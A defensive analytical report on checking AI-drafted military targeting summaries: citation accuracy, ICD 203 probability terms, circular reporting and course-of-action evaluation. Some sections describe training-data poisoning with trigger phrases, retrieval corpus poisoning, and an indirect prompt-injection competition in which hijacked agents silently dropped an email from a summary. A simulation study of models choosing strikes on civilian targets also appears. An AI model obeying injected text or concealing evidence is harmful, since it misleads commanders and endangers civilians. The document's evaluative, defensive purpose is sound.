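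The assistants did worst on fast-moving or complicated stories. 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Reporting on a possible target is usually more like reporting on the earthquake. The assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, as one would expect if their training discouraged abstaining. Newer models may do better. Between the BBC's own two rounds of tests, a few months apart, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent.

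Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which are closer to a military assistant because they retrieve documents from the companies' own libraries. They registered their plan in advance, asked more than 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. Depending on the tool, 17 to 33 percent of answers contained false information or cited a source that did not support the claim. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, made such errors more often, so retrieval seems to have helped. The best tool answered 65 percent of the questions accurately. The products date from 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

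Models also seem to make more mistakes when they have to combine more documents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three research systems in which several agents process the material in turn. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 percent of sampled sentences in one system and 14.9 percent in another, which ran a much smaller model. An agent that summarized all the documents found for a query made mistakes in 62 percent. The researchers counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes.

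That comparison used 20 research questions, and differences between the models may explain part of the gap. Another language model did the marking, and its marks matched those of human readers on 38 of 50 sentences. Still, the warehouse paragraph draws on six reports, so a low error rate on single-document summaries would give its reviewer little reassurance.

Even a low error rate per statement can produce many faulty drafts. If each of the twelve statements about the warehouse has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^12, or 21.5 percent. At 5 percent per statement, it is 46 percent.

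Real errors often cluster. An assistant that confuses two warehouses, for example, will get several statements wrong at once. At a given error rate, clustering means that fewer drafts contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. In the extreme case, a 2 percent error rate would mean that every statement was wrong in 2 percent of drafts.

### Whether linked citations solve the problem

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to Magesh and colleagues, and Palantir has promoted AIP's links to the underlying records. Links are useful because software can confirm that a document exists before displaying a link to it, which should eliminate invented sources, and because a reader can open the report in seconds instead of searching an archive. Anthropic also sells a citation feature that identifies the exact characters in the source document that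 a statement refers to.

A working link shows only that the document exists. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports with web citations in response to 130 research questions. The researchers checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the commercial models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 percent supported the facts. A reader who checked only that a link opened a page on the right subject would have missed most of these failures.

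Onweller and colleagues found that two models' citations became less accurate with more searching. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. A reviewer therefore shouldn't take a long list of sources as a sign of accuracy.

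These figures may exaggerate the problem. A language model judged whether each page supported the claim, and uncertain cases counted as failures. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the source may not have been meant to support. Other tests have produced better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, so even at the top of that range about one citation in seventeen was wrong. It cites another in which the best system reached 65 percent for citation quality.

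Links to exact passages look more promising. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced one system's written notes with verbatim extracts from the sources, its citation precision (roughly the share of citations that support their sentences) rose from 88 to 94 percent. The test had only 50 questions, so some of that gain could be chance. An extract can also mislead if it begins just after the words "the informant claims that". The full document did not support about 4 percent of the extracts in one of the systems and about 6 percent in another.

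No link, however exact, can lead a reader to a report that the draft leaves out.

### What is known about military assistants

No public trial appears to show how often an assistant in Maven or Donovan misstates the reports it cites. Onweller and colleagues tested only web sources and excluded systems that search an organization's internal documents, as a military assistant does.

The civilian rates could be too high or too low for this setting. Intelligence reports have serial numbers that software can verify, and many follow a fixed format. But they are fragmentary, full of abbreviations and often in conflict with one another. A command can only find out whether the rates are too high or too low by testing its own assistant on its own reports, and an investigator can ask whether it did.

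### What US analytic standards require

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually known as ICD 203, contains the main rules on how US intelligence analysts should present sources and doubts. It covers the intelligence community's analytic products, so it may not apply to everything a targeting cell writes, but many of the reports an assistant retrieves may follow it.

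ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, what access the source had and whether the source might be biased or trying to deceive. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets out these rules in more detail. Analysts must also separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments, consider other explanations and acknowledge significant contrary information. They must use one of two sets of terms to express probability.

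| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A summary can misstate an analyst's probability estimate by dropping or changing a single word. If an analyst wrote that the trucks "likely" belong to a supply regiment, there is a 20 to 45 percent chance that they don't. In the draft, they come "from an enemy supply regiment", which is more certain than any term on the scale. A model might also replace "likely" with "very likely" to make a sentence read better, which would move the judgment into a higher probability range.

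A summary can also overstate the probability of a conclusion that combines several judgments. If a conclusion requires two independent "likely" judgments to both be correct, its probability is between 30 and 64 percent, so the summary may be wrong to call the conclusion "likely" as well.

ICD 203 also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which is how well supported a judgment is. An analyst can have high confidence that an event has only an even chance of happening. The directive bars putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A model can easily break this rule when it condenses two sentences into one.

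The source reports don't always follow ICD 203 either. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has worked on thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used its scale. A research paper from the National Intelligence University finds that the guidance still doesn't define confidence levels clearly, despite repeated revisions. If a report uses a word that isn't on the scale, such as "possibly", the reviewer may have to ask the analyst what it meant.

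### A claim-by-claim check of the warehouse paragraph

The most reliable way to find these errors is to check the draft one statement at a time.

1. Split the paragraph into its twelve statements. Some sentences contain two, such as the one about the guard post (statements 8 and 9).
2. Open the cited report and find the words that support the statement. Notes written by another agent are not enough, because Hirsch and colleagues traced cases in which one agent invented a claim and later ones copied it.
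3. Compare the names, places, dates, numbers and words of certainty.
4. Note where the information came from, since two reports may rest on the same person.
5. Record whether the report supports the statement.
6. Search the store again, using different words, for reports that point the other way.

Suppose eight of the statements pass and the reviewer finds these problems with the other four. This example has more errors than most paragraphs should, to show several kinds.

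| Statement in the draft | What the cited report contains | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3. The firm stopped commercial deliveries in March | Report B: deliveries stopped at the firm's other depot, across the river | Wrong place |
| 5. The trucks are from an enemy supply regiment | Report D: the trucks are "likely" the regiment's | Lost caveat |
| 7. The crates are the size used for artillery rockets | Report C: crews unload crates, with no size given | Unsupported statement |
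| 11. No civilians work on the site after dark | Report E: the informant saw none on the two nights he passed | Lost caveat |

The new search also finds a seventh report, from a patrol that looked inside one morning and found the building empty. The report doesn't disprove the draft, because the crates could have been moved out before dawn, but the commander should know about it.

The case for the target is now much weaker. If the firm still uses the warehouse, some of the trucks may be its own. Without a size for the crates, the claim that they hold rockets depends mainly on the photograph from social media. The summary cites that post accurately, but checking the citation can't reveal whether somebody planted the picture.

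A reviewer who read the paragraph as a whole might still have passed it, since most of it is right. Zhang and colleagues found signs that people pass summaries that are mostly right. They took four collections of summaries that human raters had labelled faithful or unfaithful, where one unsupported sentence should have been enough to make a summary unfaithful. They had five language models rate each sentence separately. In two of the collections, the human labels matched the average sentence rating more closely than the lowest one, whichever model did the rating. The results for the other two were mixed.

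An annotator reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that human raters had passed, and confirmed 61 as errors. Officers reviewing a strike may be more careful than those raters, but recording a verdict on each statement is still safer than giving the paragraph one overall mark.

Assuming each statement takes two minutes to check, the warehouse paragraph would take 24 minutes. At the early pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, checking one such paragraph per target would take 136 hours a day, or 17 people working eight hours each. A command that can't spare 17 people should at least check every statement about what the target is, what it does and which civilians are nearby, plus a sample of the rest.

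A second language model could do a first pass, but it would raise many false alarms. The best of the five models that Zhang and colleagues used disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences. If a checker that is wrong 10 percent of the time reviewed 1,000 statements, 20 of them false, it would catch 18 of the false statements, miss two, and wrongly flag 98 true ones. More than four in five of its warnings would be wrong, and staff might learn to ignore them. Zhang and colleagues used fairly small models, and a stronger one may do better.

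### What a clean audit proves

A command may also want to know how reliable its assistant is in general. Suppose the command checks 300 statements from past drafts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, the audit can therefore rule out only error rates above about 1 percent. When a check finds no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of statements checked, so ruling out rates above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 statements with no errors.

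An error rate of 1 percent per statement still matters, because about 11 percent of twelve-statement paragraphs would contain at least one error if the errors were independent.

The audit is weaker evidence if all 300 statements come from 25 paragraphs, because errors cluster within paragraphs. It is also weaker if the auditors miss errors. If they catch only four in five, a clean result rules out error rates above 1.25 percent rather than 1 percent. The result also holds only for the model, search settings and kinds of report that the command sampled. If most of the 300 statements described rail yards and loading bays, the audit is weak evidence of how well the assistant reports who lives nearby.

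## Spotting planted material among the sources

Statement 10 in the warehouse paragraph passed the claim-by-claim check because report F does contain a photograph of rocket crates. But the check only compares a draft with its sources, so it can't show who took the photograph, whether it shows this building, or whether the enemy posted it to get a harmless warehouse bombed.

US analysts already have to consider whether a source is trying to deceive them. When a language model helps write a draft, though, an adversary's text can affect the draft before any analyst has read that text.

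### How public content reaches an assistant

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, so a model may learn from whatever an adversary publishes there. Planting text to influence a model's training is called data poisoning. A retrieval system can also fetch an adversary's article or post and give it to the model as evidence. The fetched document may even contain text addressed to the model, such as an order to disregard other reports. Because the model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, it can follow words in a document as if they were a command from its user. Researchers usually call this indirect prompt injection.

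A closed classified network offers some protection, but less than its name suggests.

| Route | What a closed network blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | New web content, until the next version of the model arrives | Everything the model learned before its installation |
| Retrieved documents | Live web searches, and outsiders adding files directly | Public posts and articles that staff or automatic feeds copy in |
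| Text mistaken for instructions | Most ways of sending data out of the network | Instructions inside an imported document, and their effect on the draft |

Report F is a public post, so a person or a feed must have copied it into the store. A reviewer should ask which public feeds the assistant can search and whether the software can leave them out.

Banning all public material would be a mistake. In the Minab case, commercial satellite images showed a school at a site that the main targeting database still listed as a military compound.

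### What a model learned in training

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of a model's training text, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, designed to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, including the largest, where they made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

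Making a model state falsehoods about a depot may be much harder than making it produce gibberish, which is also easy to notice. Anthropic describes the behaviours in the experiment as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a similar trigger. The result still matters to an evaluator because a poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, so an audit of 300 past statements would almost certainly miss the poisoning.

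Governments can influence a model without any trigger, and perhaps without intending to. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of a large open training dataset for text matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then gave an older open model, Llama 2, extra training on state-scripted news. After 6,400 examples, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's.

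Newer models still seem to have the problem. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that they complete distinctive state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study. But a model can memorize a phrase without its answers taking on the phrase's point of view.

The amount of this material in a model's training data varies by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters, supplied at most 0.6 percent of the pages in any English web crawl examined. The share was 5.3 percent for Arabic, 5.9 percent for Pashto and 17.8 percent for Uyghur. Developers can filter their training data, but a command that buys a finished model can only ask the supplier what it removed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes one development team's steps to deal with Russian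 state propaganda.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

The best-known figures on planted content come from two audits of public chatbots. In one, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that the chatbots repeated its claims 33 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48 percent of cases and were inconclusive in the other 18 percent.

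Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Working from Manchester and Bern, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. They criticized NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and confusing the repetition of false claims with debunking. The last criticism seems inconsistent with The Decoder's breakdown, which lists debunked claims separately.

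The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Only five of the 13 came from NewsGuard, and three concerned broad claims that the press had already debunked. Almost all citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, and found little evidence of deliberate manipulation. Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, describes the two audits as compatible, since propaganda does best on subjects with few competing sources.

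Data voids are a greater concern in targeting than for someone who asks a chatbot about the day's headlines, because a question about one warehouse in one town may have no press coverage at all. An adversary can also deliberately exploit such gaps. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) raises this possibility about hostile states. No fact-checker will have examined a photograph posted yesterday. Neither 5 nor 33 percent is therefore a usable estimate for a military assistant.

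### Documents planted for retrieval

A planted document can do damage even if the model never repeats it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) explains that a page closely resembling the user's question can displace genuine evidence from the limited set of retrieved passages. If the assistant fetches five passages, as in Palantir's worked example, three planted posts leave room for only two real reports.

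Planting a document that works is harder than early experiments implied. Practical systems often split documents into passages and re-rank the results before the model sees them. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that these steps severely weakened existing attacks, although an attack designed with them in mind did considerably better. *ToxicRAG* (2026) points out that a planted document succeeds only if the software retrieves it and the model then adopts its claim, so an evaluator should measure retrieval and adoption separately.

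Ordinary state media can also shift a model's answers, even when it wasn't designed to. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and let them retrieve state-media articles. Retrieving one country's media shifted the answers towards that country's claims. The study measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, which fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2. Pooling the media of all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, so adding the other side's coverage is not a reliable fix. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

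*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes protections at four stages. The software can select evidence more robustly, move suspicious documents down the ranking, have the model filter what it receives, or trace a bad answer back to the document that caused it. The first three are up to the assistant's developers, but a reviewer can do the tracing by hand.

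### Text that the model takes for an order

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models by injecting instructions. To win, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

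In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarize urgent emails, and a marketing email contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, marking a message about a critical deadline as read and leaving it out of an otherwise normal-looking summary. An intelligence summary could omit a patrol's report of an empty warehouse in the same way. Hidden instructions could also make an agent with access to tools take other actions.

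Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because the contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. A real adversary would rarely know this much. But *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, reports that an average of 19.6 percent of attacked runs were compromised across 19 models. Some of those models are older or smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

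An adversary who plants many posts can succeed even if each one is unlikely to work. If each post independently had a 0.5 percent chance of working, 200 posts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, since the assistant must first retrieve the post and similar posts tend to fail together.

None of these studies tested a military assistant, and none describes a case in which planted content misled one. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful attack may leave no trace in the draft, and a command that discovered an attack might classify it.

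### Why prose hides a shared origin

Circular reporting occurs when one claim travels through several channels and then appears to be independently confirmed. The Pravda network readily produces it. Its sites publish nothing original and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents that Wikipedia contributors have cited the sites as sources. A reader could therefore find the same claim on a dozen websites, in an encyclopedia and in a chatbot's answer, all from one original article.

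Copying also removes clues to a claim's origin. Only 12 percent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

An AI assistant's summary of an intelligence file can make one source look like several. In a list of reports, each item has its own date and author, and a reader may notice that two of them use the same picture. A summary sentence such as "Several reports indicate that the building holds rockets" removes those details and implies that the reports corroborate each other. Generating that sentence involves no check that the reports are independent. Three passages that repeat one post probably make the model more likely to write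 it, just as three separate witness accounts would.

### Tracing the warehouse photograph

Suppose the officer asks the assistant for more evidence about the rockets. It answers, "Three separate reports place rocket crates inside the warehouse," and cites report F, an article from a local news site, and a partner country's daily intelligence summary. All three mention rocket crates, so checking the citations reveals no error. The reviewer still has to find out where the information in each one came from.

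| Source | What it appears to be | Origin of the claim about rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Report F | A resident's post | A photograph from a three-week-old account whose owner nobody has identified |
| News article | A journalist's own reporting | The same photograph, cropped |
| Partner's summary | Allied intelligence | The news article, its only listed source |

All three citations have the same origin. To trace a claim like this, a reviewer follows each source's references back to the person or sensor that made the observation. Shared wording, images or mistakes suggest copying, and the earliest source is often the original. For the partner's summary, the reviewer may need to call the analyst who wrote it. If the reviewer can't find the origin, they should record it as unknown and not count the item as independent support.

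The number of origins can change the conclusion. Suppose the reviewer initially puts the chance that the building holds rockets at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that an honest witness is three times as likely to report rockets when they are there as when they are not. Three independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 27, to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. One witness whose account appears three times would multiply them by only 3, to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. If the enemy would have posted the picture whether or not the rockets existed, it is not evidence, and the chance stays at 25 percent. On the ICD 203 scale, the same three citations could therefore justify "very likely", "roughly even chance" or "unlikely".

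The reviewer should then have the assistant write the draft again without the photograph, the article or the partner's summary, because all three carry the same claim. This has to be done in a new conversation, because the model can copy from the first draft in the old one.

A single rerun isn't enough, because answers vary by chance. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, Gemini's answers differed 17 percent of the time on whether they supported a false claim, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other chatbots. Five drafts with the photograph and five without would give a rough idea of its effect.

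Suppose all five drafts written with the photograph recommend adding the warehouse to the target list, and four of the five written without the photograph recommend more reconnaissance. The recommendation then depends heavily on one anonymous post, and this should appear in the target folder where the commander will see it. If all ten drafts had recommended adding the warehouse, the photograph would matter less, but the other reports could still be wrong. Rerunning the model without the photograph also can't remove anything the model learned in training.

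The reviewer can also look for changes elsewhere in the draft. If the patrol's report of an empty building appears only in the drafts without the photograph, the three sources may have taken its place among the retrieved passages, or one of them may contain an instruction to ignore it. To find out which, the reviewer needs to see the passages exactly as the model received them, including any text that the normal display hides.

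## Testing recommended courses of action and target rankings

A draft can recommend the wrong target or course of action even if every statement in it is accurate. For example, a warehouse may hold rockets, as the draft says, but the enemy may depend more on a nearby rail bridge, or the only aircraft in range may have a more urgent task. A reviewer therefore has to compare the recommendation with the alternatives, including any that the assistant left out.

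### The five criteria for a course of action

Under US Army doctrine, staff screen each course of action against five criteria before comparing plans. Joint doctrine uses nearly the same list, with "adequate" in place of "suitable". The scoring methods in the table are suggestions and are not part of doctrine.

| Criterion | Question | How to score a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Would it accomplish the mission and follow the commander's guidance? | Mark it against each written objective |
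| Feasible | Does the force have the time, space and resources? | Recalculate ranges, flying times and stocks from the source data |
| Acceptable | Is the gain worth the cost and risk? | Have several officers rate the risk separately, including the expected civilian harm |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other plans? | Enter each plan's force, weapon, timing and route in a grid and compare the rows |
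| Complete | Does it cover who does what, when, where, why and how? | Use a checklist that includes what happens if the strike fails |

Staff can score feasibility most easily, because they can redo the arithmetic. Acceptability is the hardest criterion to score because it depends on how much risk the commander will take, and experienced officers may disagree about it. At least two officers should rate the same plans without seeing each other's ratings. If they agree on 70 percent of the plans, a tool that matches one officer's ratings on 70 percent may be doing as well as another officer would.

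The grid shows when options differ only in wording. Suppose an assistant offers three plans for the warehouse: an air strike at 2 a.m., a "rapid precision engagement" by the same aircraft at the same hour, and an air strike "with enhanced surveillance" from a drone already overhead. All three rows of the grid are the same, so the commander has only one option. Hitting the trucks on the road or watching the site for another week would be a real alternative.

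The options in Palantir's 2023 video (an F-16, long-range artillery or a ground team) would pass this check, but it is less certain that all of them were feasible. The ground team's Javelin missiles have a range of only a few kilometres, so the team would first have had to get close to a tank 30 kilometres from friendly forces.

### Trials with planning staffs

In an early trial, students in an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting used Hermes, an experimental language model for planning built by a volunteer team from Scale AI. The students had to plan how to deter an adversary without open war, and they asked Hermes about trade links, election dates and how an adversary uses its submarines. In *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, Jensen and Tadross (2023) called Hermes outstanding on questions of doctrine, but noted that language models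 tend to struggle with distances and counting, which matter in a strike plan. They logged the students' questions and held informal discussions, but reported no scores and no comparison with students who lacked the tool, and they called the exercise only illustrative. Tadross managed Scale AI's defense accounts.

*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025), a Dakota State University study, tested Palantir's AIP on developing courses of action for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. The researchers gave a model extra training on manuals and other military documents, then tried it on scenarios that senior military professionals had written. The model showed potential to produce effective plans for specific scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled map graphics poorly, and the researchers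 advised caution. Because the outputs were inconsistent, a reviewer who sees one good plan can't assume the next will be as good.

At the Army's Command and General Staff College, 14 students worked through mission analysis by hand while two others used agents they had built on Palantir Vantage. In mission analysis, staff work out their tasks, constraints and risks before developing courses of action. Weist and Kepley (2026), in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, report that the larger group took about five hours and the pair two, including an hour to set up the agents. The larger group therefore used roughly 70 hours of student labour, compared with four for the pair.

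The pair's briefing scored 60 percent "equivalence" to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. Equivalence is an odd measure of quality because 100 percent meant an exact match, so an answer better than the students' could lose marks. Weist and Kepley describe only one exercise and don't report who did the scoring.

The agents also left out elements such as risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced these omissions to gaps in the agents' instructions. The agent that wrote the slides had access only to the other agents' output, not the original orders, so it couldn't restore what they had missed. Another agent proposed the criteria for comparing later courses of action. If an assistant writes both the criteria and the plans, the reviewer should check the criteria against the commander's guidance, because an assistant can easily write a plan that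 meets its own criteria.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in much of its staff work during a training rotation in April 2026, but not to develop courses of action. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that this was because the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Three of his staff officers, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, gave a doctrinal reason in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, arguing that developing courses of action depends on tactical imagination and the commander's sense of acceptable risk.

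The staff never asked the models for plans, so the rotation did not test the quality of the models' planning. However, the officers reported that the tools' estimates of a unit's travel time were off by 30 to 60 minutes, which supports Bell's view.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published some of the clearest figures on machine-made plans, from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Software teams build planning tools within a few weeks, and the Air Force compares the results with those of crews working by hand. The Air Force doesn't identify in its accounts which tools used language models, so the figures apply to planning software in general.

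DASH-2, held in 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon against an identified target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took some 16 minutes to produce three. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that not all the machine plans were viable and that the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The official account, Deb Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive and described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It added that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

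The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also contained mistakes, but neither gives a score for the human crews.

Producing so many plans also makes them harder to check. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of every 300 would be faulty. A reviewer spending one minute on each solution would need five hours per problem to find the faulty ones, far longer than the human staff took to write three plans.

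The machines' reported advantage was much larger in DASH-3, in September 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human crews' plans. The tools took less than a minute, while the crews took about 19 minutes.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, explained some of this gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and very little time. Some participants were junior, and one had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reworked the briefing documents and spreadsheets so that its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the six companies'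 tools was ready for operational use.

The published comparison is also between the best tool and the typical crew. The average for all the tools would be more useful to a command that doesn't yet know which one will suit its problems, but neither account includes it. Data preparation matters too, because CSET found that individual units keep much of the data such tools need for supplying ammunition or planning air missions in slides and local spreadsheets. A staff that can't clean up its data beforehand shouldn't expect a 97 percent success rate.

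DASH-3 also did not fully test the kind of weather problem that had caused trouble in DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather. People instead introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but a plan can be poor even if it contains no invented facts. One participant described some outputs as "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

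The Air Force has continued the series but has not published comparable scores. In May 2026 it combined tools from the earlier rounds: one recommended actions against a target, another ranked weapons and a third added supporting forces. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes an officer whose team used a tool to complete five or six taskings in the time one tasking had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from the week's practice. Henley's account of the July round, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or viability.

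### More options, fewer slips and missing constraints

Language models seem to help most with adding to a list of ideas and keeping paperwork consistent. An article in War on the Rocks about teaching at the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College concludes that they are most obviously valuable for divergent thinking, or coming up with new possibilities before narrowing them down. A model can easily suggest a tenth plan when a tired staff might stop at three.

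The tools also did well at clerical work. The brigade staff found that software picked out tasks, constraints and deadlines from a division's order faster and with fewer errors than people scanning it by hand. Their lead plans officer also talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. Because the officers had already made the plan, the tool had fewer chances to get the tactics wrong. With the time saved, Bell said, battalions had their defensive plans ready 72 hours ahead and could rehearse them.

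But the same tools produced wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement) and control measures that were not in the original order. Software may therefore miss fewer items than a tired officer but invent some that the officer would not. A trial should count omissions and inventions separately, because a single error rate would hide the difference.

An otherwise good plan can fail because a constraint was left out. If nobody tells the assistant that the target folder bans cluster munitions, it may recommend them in a plan that meets every criterion it was given. The reviewer should start with the constraints in the commander's guidance and look for each one in the plan, because a reviewer who starts with the plan can easily overlook a constraint it doesn't mention.

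A ranking can also give too much weight to whatever is easy to count. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares this to the body counts of the Vietnam War, which units inflated to please their superiors and which only 2 percent of American commanders considered an effective measure of success. For the warehouse, the number of crates per night is easy to include in a ranking. How quickly the regiment could move its stores to another building may matter more, but no sensor measures it. Tests of the tools carry the same risk, since a plan can score well on speed and weapon range and still serve no purpose.

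### Tests of the models' judgment

Researchers have also tested models outside military software. At the US Army War College, faculty panels gave four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the oral examination the college gives its officers. Boyce (2026) reports that no panel member failed any of them. The examination tests a grasp of strategic ideas, but not practical planning tasks such as finding an aircraft with enough fuel. *WARBENCH* (2026) reports "severe and systemic capability gaps" in nine models tested on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945, and argues that earlier tests overstated models' abilities by giving them perfect information. The two results are easier to reconcile if discussing strategy is a separate skill from planning under battlefield conditions.

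*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets models choose in 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries over 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

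| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama 3.1 chose civilian strikes in only about 1.4 percent of the available slots. But the strikes were concentrated in some of the simulations. For all three models, the simulations with any civilian strikes had roughly five on average, calculated by dividing the average number of strikes by the share of simulations that had any. A staff that tried such a model only once or twice could easily see no civilian strikes.

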